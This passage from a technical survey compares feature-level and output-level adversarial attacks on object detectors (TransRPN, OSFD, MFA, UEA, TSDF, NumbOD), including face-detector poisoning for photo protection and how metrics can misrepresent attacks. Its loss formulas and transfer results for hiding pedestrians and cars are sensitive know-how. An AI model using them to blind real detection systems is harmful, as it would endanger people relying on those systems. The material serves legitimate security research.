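
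L_OSFD = Σ_l (1/N_l) · ‖F_l(T(x′)) − k · F_l(x)‖²

where T slightly rotates, resizes and blurs the altered image at each step. Leaving out the factor 1/N_l, the derivative with respect to one activation F′ is 2(F′ − kF), where F is its clean value. For an activation of 5 on the object, still unchanged, this is 2(5 − 15) = −20, so the attack weakens it. For a background activation of 0.2, it is only −0.8. The factor k thus directs the attack towards strong activations, and it also gives the attack a gradient at the very first step.

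The rotation also causes the attack to strengthen activations beside the object. A clean activation there might be 0.1, but the rotated image might have 4 because part of the object has moved into that position. The derivative is then 2(4 − 0.3) = 7.4, so the attack increases the activation. OSFD therefore weakens the object's own features and strengthens those around its edge, which blurs the boundary that the head needs to place a box.

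### Shared backbones and public backbones

Ding and colleagues give the usual reason for attacking features, which is that damage to the backbone's features should carry over to other detectors. Detectors' heads differ greatly, but many detectors use similar backbones or even the same one, often a ResNet.

A recent test supports the claim about backbones, although it used an output-level attack. In *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks*, Chen, Monteuuis and Petit (2026) raised the sum of a detector's classification and localisation losses on 1,000 street images, with a perturbation budget of 16 on the 0–255 pixel scale. They generated the perturbations below on Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone. Swin and PVT are transformer backbones.

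| Victim | Backbone | Clean mAP | mAP after the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| RetinaNet | ResNet-50 | 28.7% | 2.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 30.3% | 7.5% |
| RetinaNet | PVT | 29.8% | 12.8% |
| Faster R-CNN | Swin | 31.8% | 17.0% |

Changing the backbone but keeping the head offered much more protection than changing the head but keeping the type of backbone, which offered little. An output-level loss can also damage shared features, because its gradient passes through the backbone, so a shared backbone is a weaker argument for feature-level losses than it first appears. Feature-level losses can still help because they use none of the perturbation budget on the peculiarities of one head.

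An attacker may need only a detector's backbone, which developers often take from a published, pretrained model. In *With Great Backbones Comes Great Adversarial Transferability*, Arakelyan, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2025) tested an attack that uses only the public backbone. The attack starts from random noise and increases the cosine distance (1 minus cosine similarity) between the backbone's representations of the clean and altered images. Across 352 image classifiers built from 21 public backbones, it was nearly as successful as white-box attacks. Knowing the backbone's weights was at least as useful as knowing every training choice except the weights.

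Their claim that it beats strong query-based attacks is less convincing. They allowed the query-based attack ten queries per image, although they write that such attacks typically need 1,000 to 100,000. They also tested only classifiers, while detectors must also locate objects.

The closest evidence for detectors comes from *TransRPN*, which Li and colleagues compared with DR, an earlier attack that computes its perturbations on an ordinary ImageNet classifier. On images of 224 by 224 pixels, DR removed 32% to 67% of the mAP of nine detectors. It lowered YOLOv3's mAP from 18% to 6% and that of Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone from 22% to 12%. *TransRPN*, which had access to a proposal network, lowered the two scores to 3% and 0%, in at most 20 steps compared with DR's 1,000. A public classifier is thus enough for a partial attack, but a model trained for detection makes the attack much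 more effective.

### TransRPN: the same team moves from outputs to features

*TransRPN* is the most direct comparison of the two kinds of loss, because the same researchers had earlier attacked the scores and offsets of proposal networks with R-AP. They suspected that those losses overfitted to the network under attack. TransRPN still uses the proposal network but applies the cosine loss to three of its layers. For VGG16, these are the last layers of the third, fourth and fifth convolutional blocks. The perturbation budget was 15 on the 0–255 pixel scale.

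The score and shape terms transferred poorly, as described earlier, and the shape term was the better of the two. This table compares it with the feature loss, for two attacked backbones:

| Loss and attacked backbone | Faster R-CNN, VGG16 | Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | SSD, VGG16 | SSD, ResNet-50 | YOLOv3, MobileNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 47% | 58% | 41% | 42% | 40% |
| Shape term, VGG16 | 2% | 22% | 29% | 36% | 27% |
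| Feature loss, VGG16 | 0% | 2% | 6% | 16% | 5% |
| Shape term, ResNet-50 | 38% | 1% | 37% | 41% | 36% |
| Feature loss, ResNet-50 | 6% | 0% | 21% | 31% | 17% |

The feature loss did better in every column, and the gap is largest where the output-level loss hardly transferred. When the attack targeted a ResNet-50 backbone, the shape term took 9 points off the VGG16 version of Faster R-CNN, while the feature loss took off 41.

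Results in the same table complicate the argument from shared backbones. The feature perturbation made on ResNet-50 lowered SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone by only 11 points, far less than it lowered Faster R-CNN with VGG16. Perturbations made on VGG16 harmed this SSD more. Two backbones of the same design can learn different features when trained separately. Li and colleagues suspect that the skip connections in ResNets also weaken transfer.

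Image size may also affect how well the attack works. When all images measured 224 by 224 pixels, the VGG16 perturbation cut this SSD's mAP by 79%, from 24% to 5%, compared with a 62% cut in the main test.

On PASCAL VOC, with VGG16 in both the source and victim models, *TransRPN* clearly beat the output-level baseline, Dense Adversary Generation, but not UEA, the best attack in the comparison. Dense Adversary Generation lowered SSD's mAP from 68% to 64%, *TransRPN* lowered it to 26%, and UEA lowered it to 20%. UEA trains a separate network to generate perturbations and also disturbs internal features.

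### Multi-layer Feature-aware Attack: several scales at once

Unlike *TransRPN*, which perturbs every pixel of an image, MFA changes only the paint on a car. Chen, Zhang and colleagues rendered a car with an adjustable texture into 12,500 street scenes from the CARLA simulator and optimised the texture on YOLOv3. They took activations from the three layers that feed YOLOv3's predictions at different resolutions, because large and small objects are represented in different layers.

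They then tested the texture on ten other detectors and counted a success whenever a detector missed a car it had previously found or detected it wrongly. The main output-level baseline was FCA, which also covers the whole car. MFA succeeded in 91.7% of cases on average and FCA in 75.2%. A full-coverage version of the camouflage by Huang, Gao and colleagues, which attacks scores and boxes, reached 49.5%. MFA's lead over FCA ranged from 9.4 percentage points on SSD to 22.9 on CornerNet, whose backbone comes from a network for estimating human poses. On the detector with a Swin backbone, MFA reached 87.8% and FCA 71.7%.

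The ablations suggest that features alone do not explain this lead:

| Layers attacked | Average success of MFA |
|---|---|
| One | 76.2% |
| Two | 85.0% |
| Three | 91.7% |

With a single layer, MFA was on average hardly better than FCA. It reached 84.1% with only the middle layer and 64.9% with only the highest. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that low layers do not yet represent useful concepts and that high layers are too specific to the model. They also fitted the rendered car into the background more neatly than FCA did, but no ablation shows how much this contributed.

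MFA kept its advantage over FCA when the patterns were printed and stuck on a 1:32 toy car. Across 144 photographs, the ten detectors correctly found the unpainted car in 96.9% of cases on average, the car with FCA's pattern in 50.6%, and the car with MFA's in 32.8%.

A year earlier, Zhang and colleagues had compared their attention loss with FCA's loss under the same conditions. Their loss had the higher success rate in 19 of the 24 pairings of four source models with six victim models. When attacks were transferred from YOLOv3 to Faster R-CNN, their loss had a success rate of 83.3%, compared with 35.5% for FCA. But on Deformable DETR, a later relative of DETR, FCA was slightly ahead, with 71.7% against 68.5%.

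ATA, another attack on attention maps, treats object and background alike, and it did much worse in some tests. An ATA attack made on YOLOv5 succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 12.2% of cases, compared with 68.2% for FCA. Moving the loss to internal activations can therefore weaken an attack as well as strengthen it.

### Object-Aware Significant Feature Distortion: the same and different backbones

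Ding and colleagues ran the broadest of these comparisons. They made perturbations on four detectors and tested each on seven others, using 2,000 PASCAL VOC images and a budget of only 5 on the 0–255 pixel scale. The output-level baseline was a version of TOG that raises the whole training loss. NRDM, a feature-level baseline, uses the plain squared distance.

This table gives the mAP, on COCO's stricter measure, after attacks made on VFNet, a one-stage detector with a ResNet-50 backbone:

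| Victim | Backbone | Clean | TOG | NRDM | OSFD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR | ResNet-50 | 62.3% | 4.6% | 1.9% | 0.1% |
| YOLOF | ResNet-50 | 59.1% | 13.0% | 6.6% | 0.4% |
| FCOS | ResNet-50 | 58.4% | 10.5% | 6.2% | 0.5% |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 62.2% | 16.8% | 9.6% | 1.2% |
| YOLOv3 | Darknet-53 | 52.1% | 28.3% | 19.5% | 6.5% |
| Mask R-CNN | Swin | 65.6% | 37.2% | 27.3% | 8.8% |
| YOLOX | CSPDarknet | 71.7% | 40.5% | 25.7% | 11.9% |

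All three attacks transferred best to detectors with the same backbone, even to DETR, whose head has little in common with VFNet's. On the last three victims, which have no ResNet, average mAP was 35.3% under TOG and 9.1% under OSFD. OSFD's absolute advantage was larger where the backbones differed.

Across all seven unseen victims, the average mAP for each source model was:

| Attacked detector | TOG | NRDM | OSFD |
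|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv3 | 37.3% | 27.2% | 11.8% |
| VFNet | 21.5% | 13.8% | 4.2% |
| Faster R-CNN | 13.0% | 14.7% | 3.9% |
| Mask R-CNN | 12.3% | 12.3% | 5.4% |

The plain distance beat TOG on two source models, tied on one and lost on one, so the choice of feature loss matters a great deal. FDA, which weakens above-average activations and strengthens the rest, did even worse when the attack was made on Mask R-CNN. It left the other detectors with an average mAP of 43.7% and Mask R-CNN itself with 8.8%, whereas TOG left Mask R-CNN with 0.0%. The accuracy Mask R-CNN kept is a practical example of a feature change that only partly affects the head's output.

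OSFD also depends heavily on its image transformations. Without them, perturbations made on Faster R-CNN left the unseen detectors with 19.5%, a weaker attack than TOG's 13.0%. But TOG used random resizing and padding. A fairer comparison, in which OSFD used the same resizing and padding in place of its own transformations, favours OSFD's loss. OSFD then left the detectors with 5.8%, and it also beat TOG on the other three source models.

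In *TransRPN*, by contrast, random resizing and padding made perturbations generated on VGG16 less effective against every unseen detector. YOLOv3's mAP under attack, for example, rose from 5% to 11%. So a transformation that helps one feature loss may harm another.

A detector attacked with OSFD can still output many boxes even when its mAP is low. Ding and colleagues found that OSFD suppressed the original box but often produced many new ones on and around the object in the attacked model, and sometimes split a large object into several smaller boxes. One would expect this from strengthening the features at an object's edge.

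### What newer tests add

Evidence from 2025 and 2026 shows more clearly that the backbone matters than that feature losses are superior. Chen, Monteuuis and Petit found strong transfer between ResNets, but sharing a Swin backbone made less difference. Perturbations made on Faster R-CNN with Swin lowered the mAP of Mask2Former, a segmentation model with the same type of backbone, from 21.0% to 7.1%. Perturbations made on Mask2Former lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN only from 31.8% to 22.4%.

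Older feature losses may also work poorly with transformers. *Boosting Generative Adversarial Transferability with Self-supervised Vision Transformer Features* (2025) reports that existing feature-level attacks could not take full advantage of a transformer's features. It also reports that combining features from two transformers improved on using either one alone by 13.7% on average. Those tests used classifiers, so they only suggest what might help against detectors.

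*AdvSerial* attacks pedestrian detectors by suppressing semantic features, but the detector's head still affected how well the attack transferred. A patch made on YOLOv5 succeeded against YOLOv2 in 87.05% of cases, while patches made on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in only 3.81% to 29.90%. Transfer from Deformable DETR to YOLO models reached about 74%, compared with 16.19% to 61.90% in the other direction. *AdvSerial* attributes the decline to mismatched heads and training objectives, a problem that feature-level attacks should avoid. However, a patch can alter far less of the image than a whole-image perturbation, and the patch's loss also includes objectness.

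Output-level attacks can transfer better than the older baselines suggest. Pham and colleagues generated perturbations on YOLOv8 and reported success rates of 80.44% against Faster R-CNN, 84.37% against RetinaNet and 73.61% against a detector with a Swin backbone. Dense Adversary Generation reached 16.23% in the same test. Their distortion limit differs from the per-pixel limits in *TransRPN* and OSFD, so these rates do not establish which kind of loss is stronger.

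*A Unified Spatial Alignment Framework for Highly Transferable Transformation-Based Attacks* (2026) notes that OSFD rotates images by at most 7 degrees and enlarges them by at most a factor of 1.1, whereas attacks on classifiers get much of their transferability from larger transformations. An output-level attack that could use such transformations on detectors would be a tougher baseline than the version of TOG that OSFD beat, and how OSFD would compare with it remains open.

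## Combining output-level and feature-level losses

An output-level attack may exploit peculiarities of one detector's head, and a feature-level attack may change activations that the head hardly uses. Several attacks try to avoid both problems by minimising a weighted sum:

L = λ_out · L_out + λ_feat · L_feat

The output-level loss L_out can contain the score term, the box term or a loss on class labels. The feature-level loss L_feat compares the activations with their clean values or with a chosen pattern, with its sign set so that lower values are better for the attacker.

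### Two features and two heads

Suppose two detectors, with heads A and B, share a backbone that produces two features, F₁ and F₂, both equal to 1 on the clean image. Head A's confidence score is F₁ and head B's is F₂. Both use a detection threshold of 0.5. The attacker knows head A but not head B, and can move the features by a total distance of at most 1.

An attack on A's score moves the features from (1, 1) to (0, 1), so detector A misses the object but B still reports it with a score of 1. Changing F₂ alone gives (1, 0), which hides the object from B but leaves A's score unchanged. If the attack moves both features equally, each falls by 1/√2, or 0.71, to give about (0.29, 0.29), and both detectors miss the object.

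This is only an illustration, and it assumes the detectors share features. If B had its own backbone, the same pixels might change its features quite differently, as happened between separately trained ResNet-50 backbones in the *TransRPN* tests.

In the example, minimising F₁² + F₂² takes the attacker to (0.29, 0.29) without an output-level term. Using the squared distance from (1, 1) as the loss would not single out that point, because the distance is the same everywhere on the circle of radius 1 around (1, 1). Adding A's score to the squared distance sends the attack back to (0, 1). Adding λF₁² to F₁² + F₂², as a score term for A, makes the attack change F₁ more and F₂ less. Once λ exceeds about 5.5, F₂ stays above 0.5 and B finds the object again.

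An output-level term becomes useful when the backbone also produces features that neither head uses. Suppose there are five features, all equal to 1, and three of them are irrelevant to both heads:

| Loss | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|
| A's score only | 0 | 1 |
| All five features, squared | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| All five features, plus 1.25 · F₁² | 0.40 | 0.60 |

The feature loss now spreads the change so thinly that both detectors still find the object. The combined loss hides the object from A and lowers B's score, but not enough to hide it from B. Combining the losses helps because the output-level term keeps the attack effective against the head the attacker knows, while the feature-level term weakens features that an unknown head might use.

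The chain rule gives a more general version of the argument. If a head computes a score s = h(F) from activations F, a small change ΔF alters the score by about

Δs ≈ Σ_j (∂h/∂F_j) · ΔF_j

When ΔF is perpendicular to the gradient of h, this sum is zero and the score does not change to first order. If a score depends on 512 activations, 511 independent directions are perpendicular to the gradient, and a feature loss that does not use the head may push the activations along any of them. A large change can still alter the score because heads are not linear, but it may not lower it.

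The same formula shows the weakness of an output-level attack. An activation F_j for which ∂h/∂F_j is zero contributes nothing to the attack's gradient, even if another detector's head depends on it heavily. It may still change as a side effect, because each pixel influences many activations. Such side effects probably explain much of the success of output-level attacks that transfer to other heads.

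### UEA: adding a feature loss to a class loss

*Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (Wei, Liang and colleagues, 2018) provides the most direct test of combining output-level and feature-level losses. It introduced the Unified and Efficient Adversary (UEA), which trains a generator, a network that takes a clean image and outputs an altered one. The trained generator produces an altered image in 0.01 seconds, compared with 9.3 seconds for Dense Adversary Generation, which optimises each image separately.

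The generator minimises

L = L_GAN + 0.05 · L₂ + L_class + Σ_m ε_m · ‖A_m ∘ (X_m − R_m)‖₂

L_GAN and L₂ keep the altered image close to the original. L_class is the loss from Dense Adversary Generation, applied to Faster R-CNN proposals with a score of at least 0.7. The last term, the feature loss, pulls the activations X_m of layer m towards a fixed random pattern R_m. The symbol ∘ means that each difference is multiplied by its attention weight in A_m.

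To compute these weights, Wei and colleagues take the 300 highest-scoring proposals. For each pixel, they add up the scores of the proposals that cover it and divide by 300. A pixel on a car might lie inside 60 proposals with an average score of 0.9, which gives a weight of 0.18. A pixel of sky inside two proposals that each score 0.3 gets a weight of 0.002. Because the weights depend on the proposal network's output, the feature loss is not purely feature-level.

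Wei and colleagues trained one version of the generator with the class loss and another with both losses. On Faster R-CNN, the model used for training, the two versions performed similarly. On SSD, the class loss alone had a limited effect and the combination was much stronger. This is better evidence for combining the losses than the earlier comparison with Dense Adversary Generation, which also produces the perturbation differently.

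The ablation supports adding a feature-level loss to an output-level loss, but only under favourable conditions, since both detectors use a VGG16 backbone, much like the two heads in the example. Wei and colleagues did not train a version with the feature loss alone, so the class loss may have contributed nothing to the result on SSD. UEA's 6-point lead over the feature-only *TransRPN* on SSD doesn't show whether the class loss helped, because UEA also attacks different layers and uses a generator.

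On video frames from the ImageNet VID dataset, UEA also lowered the mAP of Faster R-CNN from 43% to 3% and that of SSD from 50% to 6%. These tests did not measure the effect of each loss separately.

### Jamming face detectors to protect photographs

People can use these attacks to defend their own photographs against whoever collects them to train software that swaps faces in videos. Such software needs many cropped images of a face, and it usually finds the faces with a detector. In *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2019) proposed adding perturbations that make the detector fail, so that the photographs are hard to turn into training data.

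In *Hiding Faces in Plain Sight*, a later study with the same main title, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024) developed this idea into FacePoison. They assume that users can alter their photographs before uploading them but have no control afterwards. Users do not know which detector a collector will run, so the perturbation has to transfer across detectors.

FacePoison attacks only features, largely because backbones vary less than heads. Zhu and colleagues note that most face detectors use one of four backbone families: VGG, ResNet, MobileNet or ShuffleNet. They add that features contain the information that determines the output, so damaging them should cause wrong detections.

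Their loss is Σ_i α_i · (M_i · h_i′), where h_i′ contains the attacked activations of layer i, α_i is a weight, and M_i is a map that marks the important activations. To compute this map, they take the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked activations of the last feature layer, and compute its gradient with respect to each attacked layer. They don't use the detector's training loss because the map would then depend on the type of detector.

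Using only a feature-level loss makes the method easier to apply to different detectors, but weakens the claim that damaged features should lead to wrong detections. The cosine similarity can fall because of changes in activations that the detection head ignores, and M_i would mark those activations as important too. A user with access to a few popular face detectors could add an output-level loss to check that the damaged features affect the outputs of at least those detectors.

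### The Two-Stage Defense Framework

Zheng and colleagues add such a loss in their Two-Stage Defense Framework (TSDF). Its interruption perturbation distorts the pictures that an existing deepfake model makes from a protected photograph. Retraining the model on protected photographs can overcome this protection, so TSDF adds a poisoning perturbation, which makes face detectors fail while the training data is being prepared.

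The poisoning perturbation combines L_output, the score and box terms introduced at the start, with a feature loss. Zheng and colleagues first add up the activations of several face detectors, each with its own weight:

F_fused = Σ_i α_i · D_i(x)

For each attacked layer l, the feature loss then compares this sum with a target:

L_feat = Σ_l w_l · ‖F_l − (−F_l,clean + ν · M_d)‖²

Here F_l is the fused activation of the altered image, F_l,clean is the same activation for the clean image, w_l is the layer's weight, and M_d marks the regions where the poisoning perturbation may go. The constant ν sets the size of an additional shift. If ν is zero, the target is the clean activation with its sign reversed.

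L_feat depends on the sum of the detectors' activations, so it can reach zero even when the attack leaves one detector unaffected. An output-level loss could penalize this. Suppose two detectors each have an activation of 1 and a weight of 1, and ν is zero. The clean sum is 2 and the target is −2. If the attack moves one detector's activation to −3 and leaves the other's at 1, the sum reaches its target and L_feat is zero, although the second detector works as before. L_output would still be large if it included the second detector's boxes, but its formula sums over detected boxes without specifying which detectors they come from.

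### An inconsistent sign

Zheng and colleagues combine the two losses as

L_total = L_feat − L_output

They write that the attack maximises L_total. But their update rule subtracts the gradient of L_total from the perturbation, which minimises it.

The two directions have very different effects. If an activation has a clean value of 2 and ν is zero, then L_feat = (F + 2)², which starts at 16. Raising the activation to 3 increases L_feat to 25, and lowering it to −2 reduces L_feat to zero.

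| Direction | Effect on the clean activation | Effect on scores and boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Maximise L_feat − L_output | Strengthens it | Lowers scores and shrinks boxes |
| Minimise L_feat − L_output | Reverses it | Raises scores and moves boxes away from the minimal target |

When ν is zero, neither minimising nor maximising the combined loss makes both terms work as intended. The simplest correction is to minimise L_feat + L_output, which would reverse the activations, lower the scores and shrink the boxes, and would fit the update rule.

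The other option is to keep the formula and change the update rule to maximise L_total. This could work if ν is large. If ν · M_d is 10 in the example, the target is 8 instead of −2, and moving away from it lowers the activation from its clean value of 2. But this holds only for activations smaller than half of ν · M_d. Maximising the loss would increase larger activations, which are often the ones that respond to the face.

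The perturbations did impair face detectors, so the implementation may well use a consistent sign. Alternatively, the feature loss may have caused all of the impairment, outweighing an output-level loss that worked against the attack. Zheng and colleagues promise to release their code, which would settle the question. Until then, the printed equations are not a reliable guide to combining the losses.

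### What TSDF does to face detectors

Zheng and colleagues computed their perturbation from 128 photographs in CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, and added it to every image in the test set. They used 50 iterations for interruption and 20 for poisoning, with a perturbation budget of 0.05. They tested DSFD and S3FD, two face detectors with VGG16 backbones, and RetinaFace, a third with a small MobileNet backbone. They measured performance by the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall.

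| Perturbation | DSFD | RetinaFace | S3FD |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Random noise | 0.99 | 0.87 | 0.99 |
| Dense Adversary Generation | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| FacePoison | 0.86 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| TSDF | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 |

TSDF also had the lowest scores on two other sets of faces, between 0.75 and 0.85. But at an F1 score of 0.78, a collector would still get most of the photographs, because the detector must have found 64% of the faces if all its detections were correct, and more if some were false.

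Dense Adversary Generation attacks only outputs, FacePoison attacks only features and TSDF attacks both. The methods also differ in their loss formulas and in how they use the detectors, so the table does not isolate the effect of combining the losses. In addition, Zheng and colleagues re-implemented both baselines. On RetinaFace, random noise lowered the F1 score more than either baseline did, which suggests that the re-implementations were weak or poorly suited to this detector. A comparison with the original FacePoison implementation should be possible, because Zhu and colleagues have published its code and one of them, Yuezun Li, also co-authored the TSDF study.

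The tests also provide little evidence about whether the attack transfers to other face detectors, which a collector may use. Zheng and colleagues optimise against several detectors but name only the three they use for testing.

In a further experiment, two face-editing models, StarGAN and AttGAN, were retrained on protected photographs. The results were measured by the structural similarity between the forged and original images, which is 1 for identical images and falls as distortion increases. Similarity rose from 0.59 to 0.77 under CMUA and from 0.45 to 0.65 under FOUND, two defences that use only interruption, so the models had partly learned to overcome the protection. Under TSDF, similarity fell from 0.46 to 0.31.

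Training on poisoned data damaged StarGAN more than AttGAN. On clean photographs, StarGAN's similarity fell from 0.72 to 0.44, while AttGAN's fell from 0.89 to 0.85. This experiment tests the poisoning stage as a whole, so it does not show how much L_output contributed.

The ablations don't isolate L_output either. One varies the threshold τ that controls where the poisoning perturbation may go, and the other compares different versions of the interruption loss. Without poisoning (τ = 0), the F1 scores return to 0.99 for DSFD and RetinaFace and 1.00 for S3FD. The poisoning stage therefore causes the failures, but this test removes L_feat and L_output together. Zheng and colleagues argue that attacking both levels makes it harder for a deepfake model to adapt, but none of their experiments compares attacking one level with attacking both.

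### NumbOD: a combination without internal features

*NumbOD* may look like another combined attack, because Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *NumbOD*, write that they use a detector's output features. They mean its final boxes and class probabilities, not the activations of its backbone. Its ablation is still relevant here, because it tests a classification term and a box term separately. The full loss is

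L = L_loc + 100 · L_cls + L_low − L_high

For each object, Zhou and colleagues select the boxes that overlap it most. The box loss includes boxes with any label, but the classification loss, L_cls, includes only boxes with the correct label. L_cls is the average of log(p_true) − log(p_bg), where p_true and p_bg are the probabilities of the correct class and the background.

With a softmax, this difference equals the correct class's logit minus the background's logit. Its gradient is therefore 1 for the correct class's logit and −1 for the background's, however confident the detector is. Unlike the cross-entropy losses described earlier, this loss keeps the same logit gradients after the object has disappeared, and the weight of 100 multiplies them.

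L_loc pulls both corners of each box towards the point (0, 0), the top left corner of the image. Zhou and colleagues write that this shifts and compresses the boxes, but the effect depends on the units. They use the Smooth L1 loss, which grows in proportion to the distance when the distance is large and to its square when it is small. If coordinates are in pixels, nearly all distances are large, and the horizontal part of the loss is, up to a constant,

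x₁ + x₂ = 2 · u

where u is the horizontal centre of the box. The width cancels out. Shrinking a box around its centre from 100 pixels to 10 leaves the loss unchanged, so the attack only moves the box until it reaches the edge of the image. In Zheng and colleagues' box term, with its target inside the box, the position cancels out and the size remains.

If coordinates are fractions of the image size, all distances are at most 1, so the standard Smooth L1 loss is quadratic. Its horizontal part is (x₁² + x₂²)/2 = u² + w²/4, which falls when the box moves towards the edge or shrinks.

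A wavelet transform separates the image's smooth shapes from its fine textures. L_low keeps changes to the shapes small, and L_high makes changes to the textures large. Both terms depend only on the image, not on the detector, so they influence what kind of noise the attack adds but can't direct it at an object.

Zhou and colleagues used NumbOD to attack nine detectors, with full access to each and a perturbation limit of 8/255. On COCO, the detectors' mAP at an IoU threshold of 0.5 fell from 47.6–60.8% to 0.3–5.5%. NumbOD reduced Faster R-CNN's mAP to 0.4%, compared with 3.4% for Dense Adversary Generation and 8.9% for TOG.

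Leaving out some of the four loss terms weakened the attack on Faster R-CNN in every variant tested. This supports using a box term and a classification term together to lower the mAP of a known detector. But mAP does not distinguish hidden objects from misplaced boxes, and the test did not cover transfer to other detectors.

### Conflicting gradients and a shared budget

Two losses can both be useful alone and still interfere when an attack adds them. The following table gives the gradients of an output-level and a feature-level loss with respect to two pixels:

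| Loss | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| L_out | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| L_feat | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Sum | 0.3 | −0.2 |

An attack on L_out alone would darken both pixels, and an attack on L_feat alone would brighten both, so the two gradients have a negative dot product. A sign step of size α on the summed loss darkens pixel 1 and brightens pixel 2, which lowers L_out by 0.3α and L_feat by 0.2α.

This compromise depends on how the losses are scaled. Multiplying L_feat by ten changes its gradient to (−1, −3) and the sum to (−0.6, −2.9). The step now brightens both pixels and raises L_out by 0.5α. A combined attack can therefore reduce its total loss but hide objects from the known detector less effectively than an attack using the output-level loss alone.

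One remedy is to scale the two gradients to the same length before adding them. In the example, this restores the useful step whatever the original scale of L_feat, but it doesn't resolve a conflict between the gradients' directions. If they point in exactly opposite directions, they cancel after scaling and the attack stops making progress.

The published weights don't show how well the losses are balanced. UEA weights its class loss at 1 and its feature loss at 0.0001 and 0.0002 for the two layers. These weights can't be compared directly, because the class loss sums score differences over many proposals, while the feature loss is a distance across a whole feature map. The ablation shows that the feature loss mattered despite its tiny weight. TSDF's formula weights L_feat and L_output equally, but L_feat grows with the number and size of the activations, so it could easily dominate unless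 the layer weights w_l correct for this.

Losses that are well balanced at the start may also become unbalanced during the attack. The gradient of the squared score shrinks as the score approaches zero, so a feature loss with a fixed weight accounts for a growing share of each step. In NumbOD, the classification loss continues to act on boxes that the detector already treats as background. An attacker could check the detector's output at every step and reduce the weight of any loss that has achieved its goal, but UEA, TSDF and NumbOD don't describe such a schedule.

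Even losses with compatible gradients share one perturbation budget. TSDF faces this problem with interruption and poisoning. If the interruption perturbation has already changed a pixel by 0.04 and poisoning would add another 0.03, the limit of 0.05 cuts the total, and most of the second change is lost. Zheng and colleagues therefore confine poisoning to pixels where the interruption perturbation W₀ is weak, using the mask

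M_d = exp(−β · |W₀|) if |W₀| < τ, and 0 otherwise

The exponential reduces the poisoning perturbation gradually as |W₀| grows, at a rate set by β. Since W₀ never exceeds 0.05, the thresholds of 0.2 and above make sense only if the comparison uses a rescaled version of W₀. Raising τ gives more of the image to poisoning:

| Threshold τ | F1, RetinaFace | F1, DSFD | F1, S3FD | Interruption success, AttGAN |
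|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 96.06% |
| 0.2 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 94.56% |
| 0.3 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 92.55% |
| 0.4 | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.19 | 0.06% |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.00% |

Zheng and colleagues chose 0.3, just before the point where interruption stops working on AttGAN. More poisoning brings a small gain for RetinaFace and DSFD but a very large one for S3FD. The S3FD values at high thresholds may be unreliable, because the value at τ = 0.5 is 0.70 in the text but 0.23 in the table. This trade-off is between interruption and poisoning, but L_feat and L_output must similarly share the poisoning part of the budget, where no mask separates them.

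### Which claims rest on ablations

Of these experiments, only UEA's ablation adds a feature-level loss to an otherwise unchanged output-level attack. It supports the claim that adding this loss improves transfer from one source model to one victim with the same type of backbone. NumbOD's ablation instead supports the claim that box and classification losses complement each other against a known detector.

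The reverse claim, that adding an output-level loss improves a feature-level attack, rests on reasoning rather than experiment. The chain rule explains why such a loss could help, and the sum of activations in TSDF is a case where it might. To test the claim, Zheng and colleagues would have to run their attack with L_feat alone, L_output alone and both, at the same budget and with corrected signs, and evaluate each version on face detectors that they had not used to build the perturbation.

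## Results across detectors and through a camera

How strong an attack looks depends on the measure, the detection threshold and the baseline. Published results differ in all three, so two studies can report similar figures for very different attacks.

### What each measure counts

Recall measures the success of a hiding attack more directly than mAP, which also falls because of false boxes, wrong labels and poorly fitting boxes. Nguyen and colleagues list several other measures. The false negative rate is the share of real objects missed, or 1 minus recall. The fooling ratio is the share of images on which the attack succeeded, but each study defines success differently, so they left it out of their comparison. Image-level blind degree is the share of images in which the detector still reports at least one object, so despite its name, a lower value means a more successful attack.

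Suppose a photograph shows 20 people and an attack hides 19 of them. Recall is 5%, which makes the attack look very strong. The attack fails if success requires an empty list of detections, but it passes Cao and colleagues' test, which requires only that at least one person be completely hidden, so hiding one person would count the same as hiding 19.

Papers also define "attack success rate" differently. Chow and colleagues use it for the share of detected objects that disappear, while Lian and colleagues use it for the relative fall in mAP or in the detection rate. A fall in mAP from 68.9% to 26.1% is a success rate of 62% by Lian and colleagues' definition, but it does not mean that 62% of the objects disappeared.

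### One attack at several thresholds

Suppose a detector finds all ten pedestrians in a clean image with scores above 0.6. After an attack, their scores are 0.45, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30, 0.28, 0.22, 0.18, 0.15, 0.08 and 0.04. The boxes still fit, and there are no false detections.

| Detection threshold | Pedestrians found | Share hidden | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 5 | 50% | 0.5 |
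| 0.1 | 8 | 20% | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 0% | 1 |

The attack looks perfect at a threshold of 0.5 and weak at 0.1. An operator could detect eight of the ten pedestrians by lowering the threshold to 0.1, but would also get more false alarms on ordinary images.

Real detectors show the same effect. Lian and colleagues rendered a person turning through 360 degrees, one frame per degree, first against plain grey and then against an adversarial pattern. They counted the share of frames in which each detector found the person:

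| Detector and background | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5s, grey | 100% | 100% | 99.4% | 92.5% |
| YOLOv5s, pattern | 91.7% | 49.7% | 13.1% | 0.3% |
| YOLOv5x, grey | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| YOLOv5x, pattern | 98.9% | 85.8% | 64.4% | 51.7% |

Against YOLOv5s, the smaller model, the same pattern is almost useless at a threshold of 0.25 and almost perfect at 0.55. Reporting only one of these columns would misrepresent the attack, even though each figure is correct.

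### Attack Anything: changing only the background

The pattern comes from *Attack Anything*, whose loss on scores and box sizes appeared earlier. The attack leaves the objects untouched and replaces everything around them:

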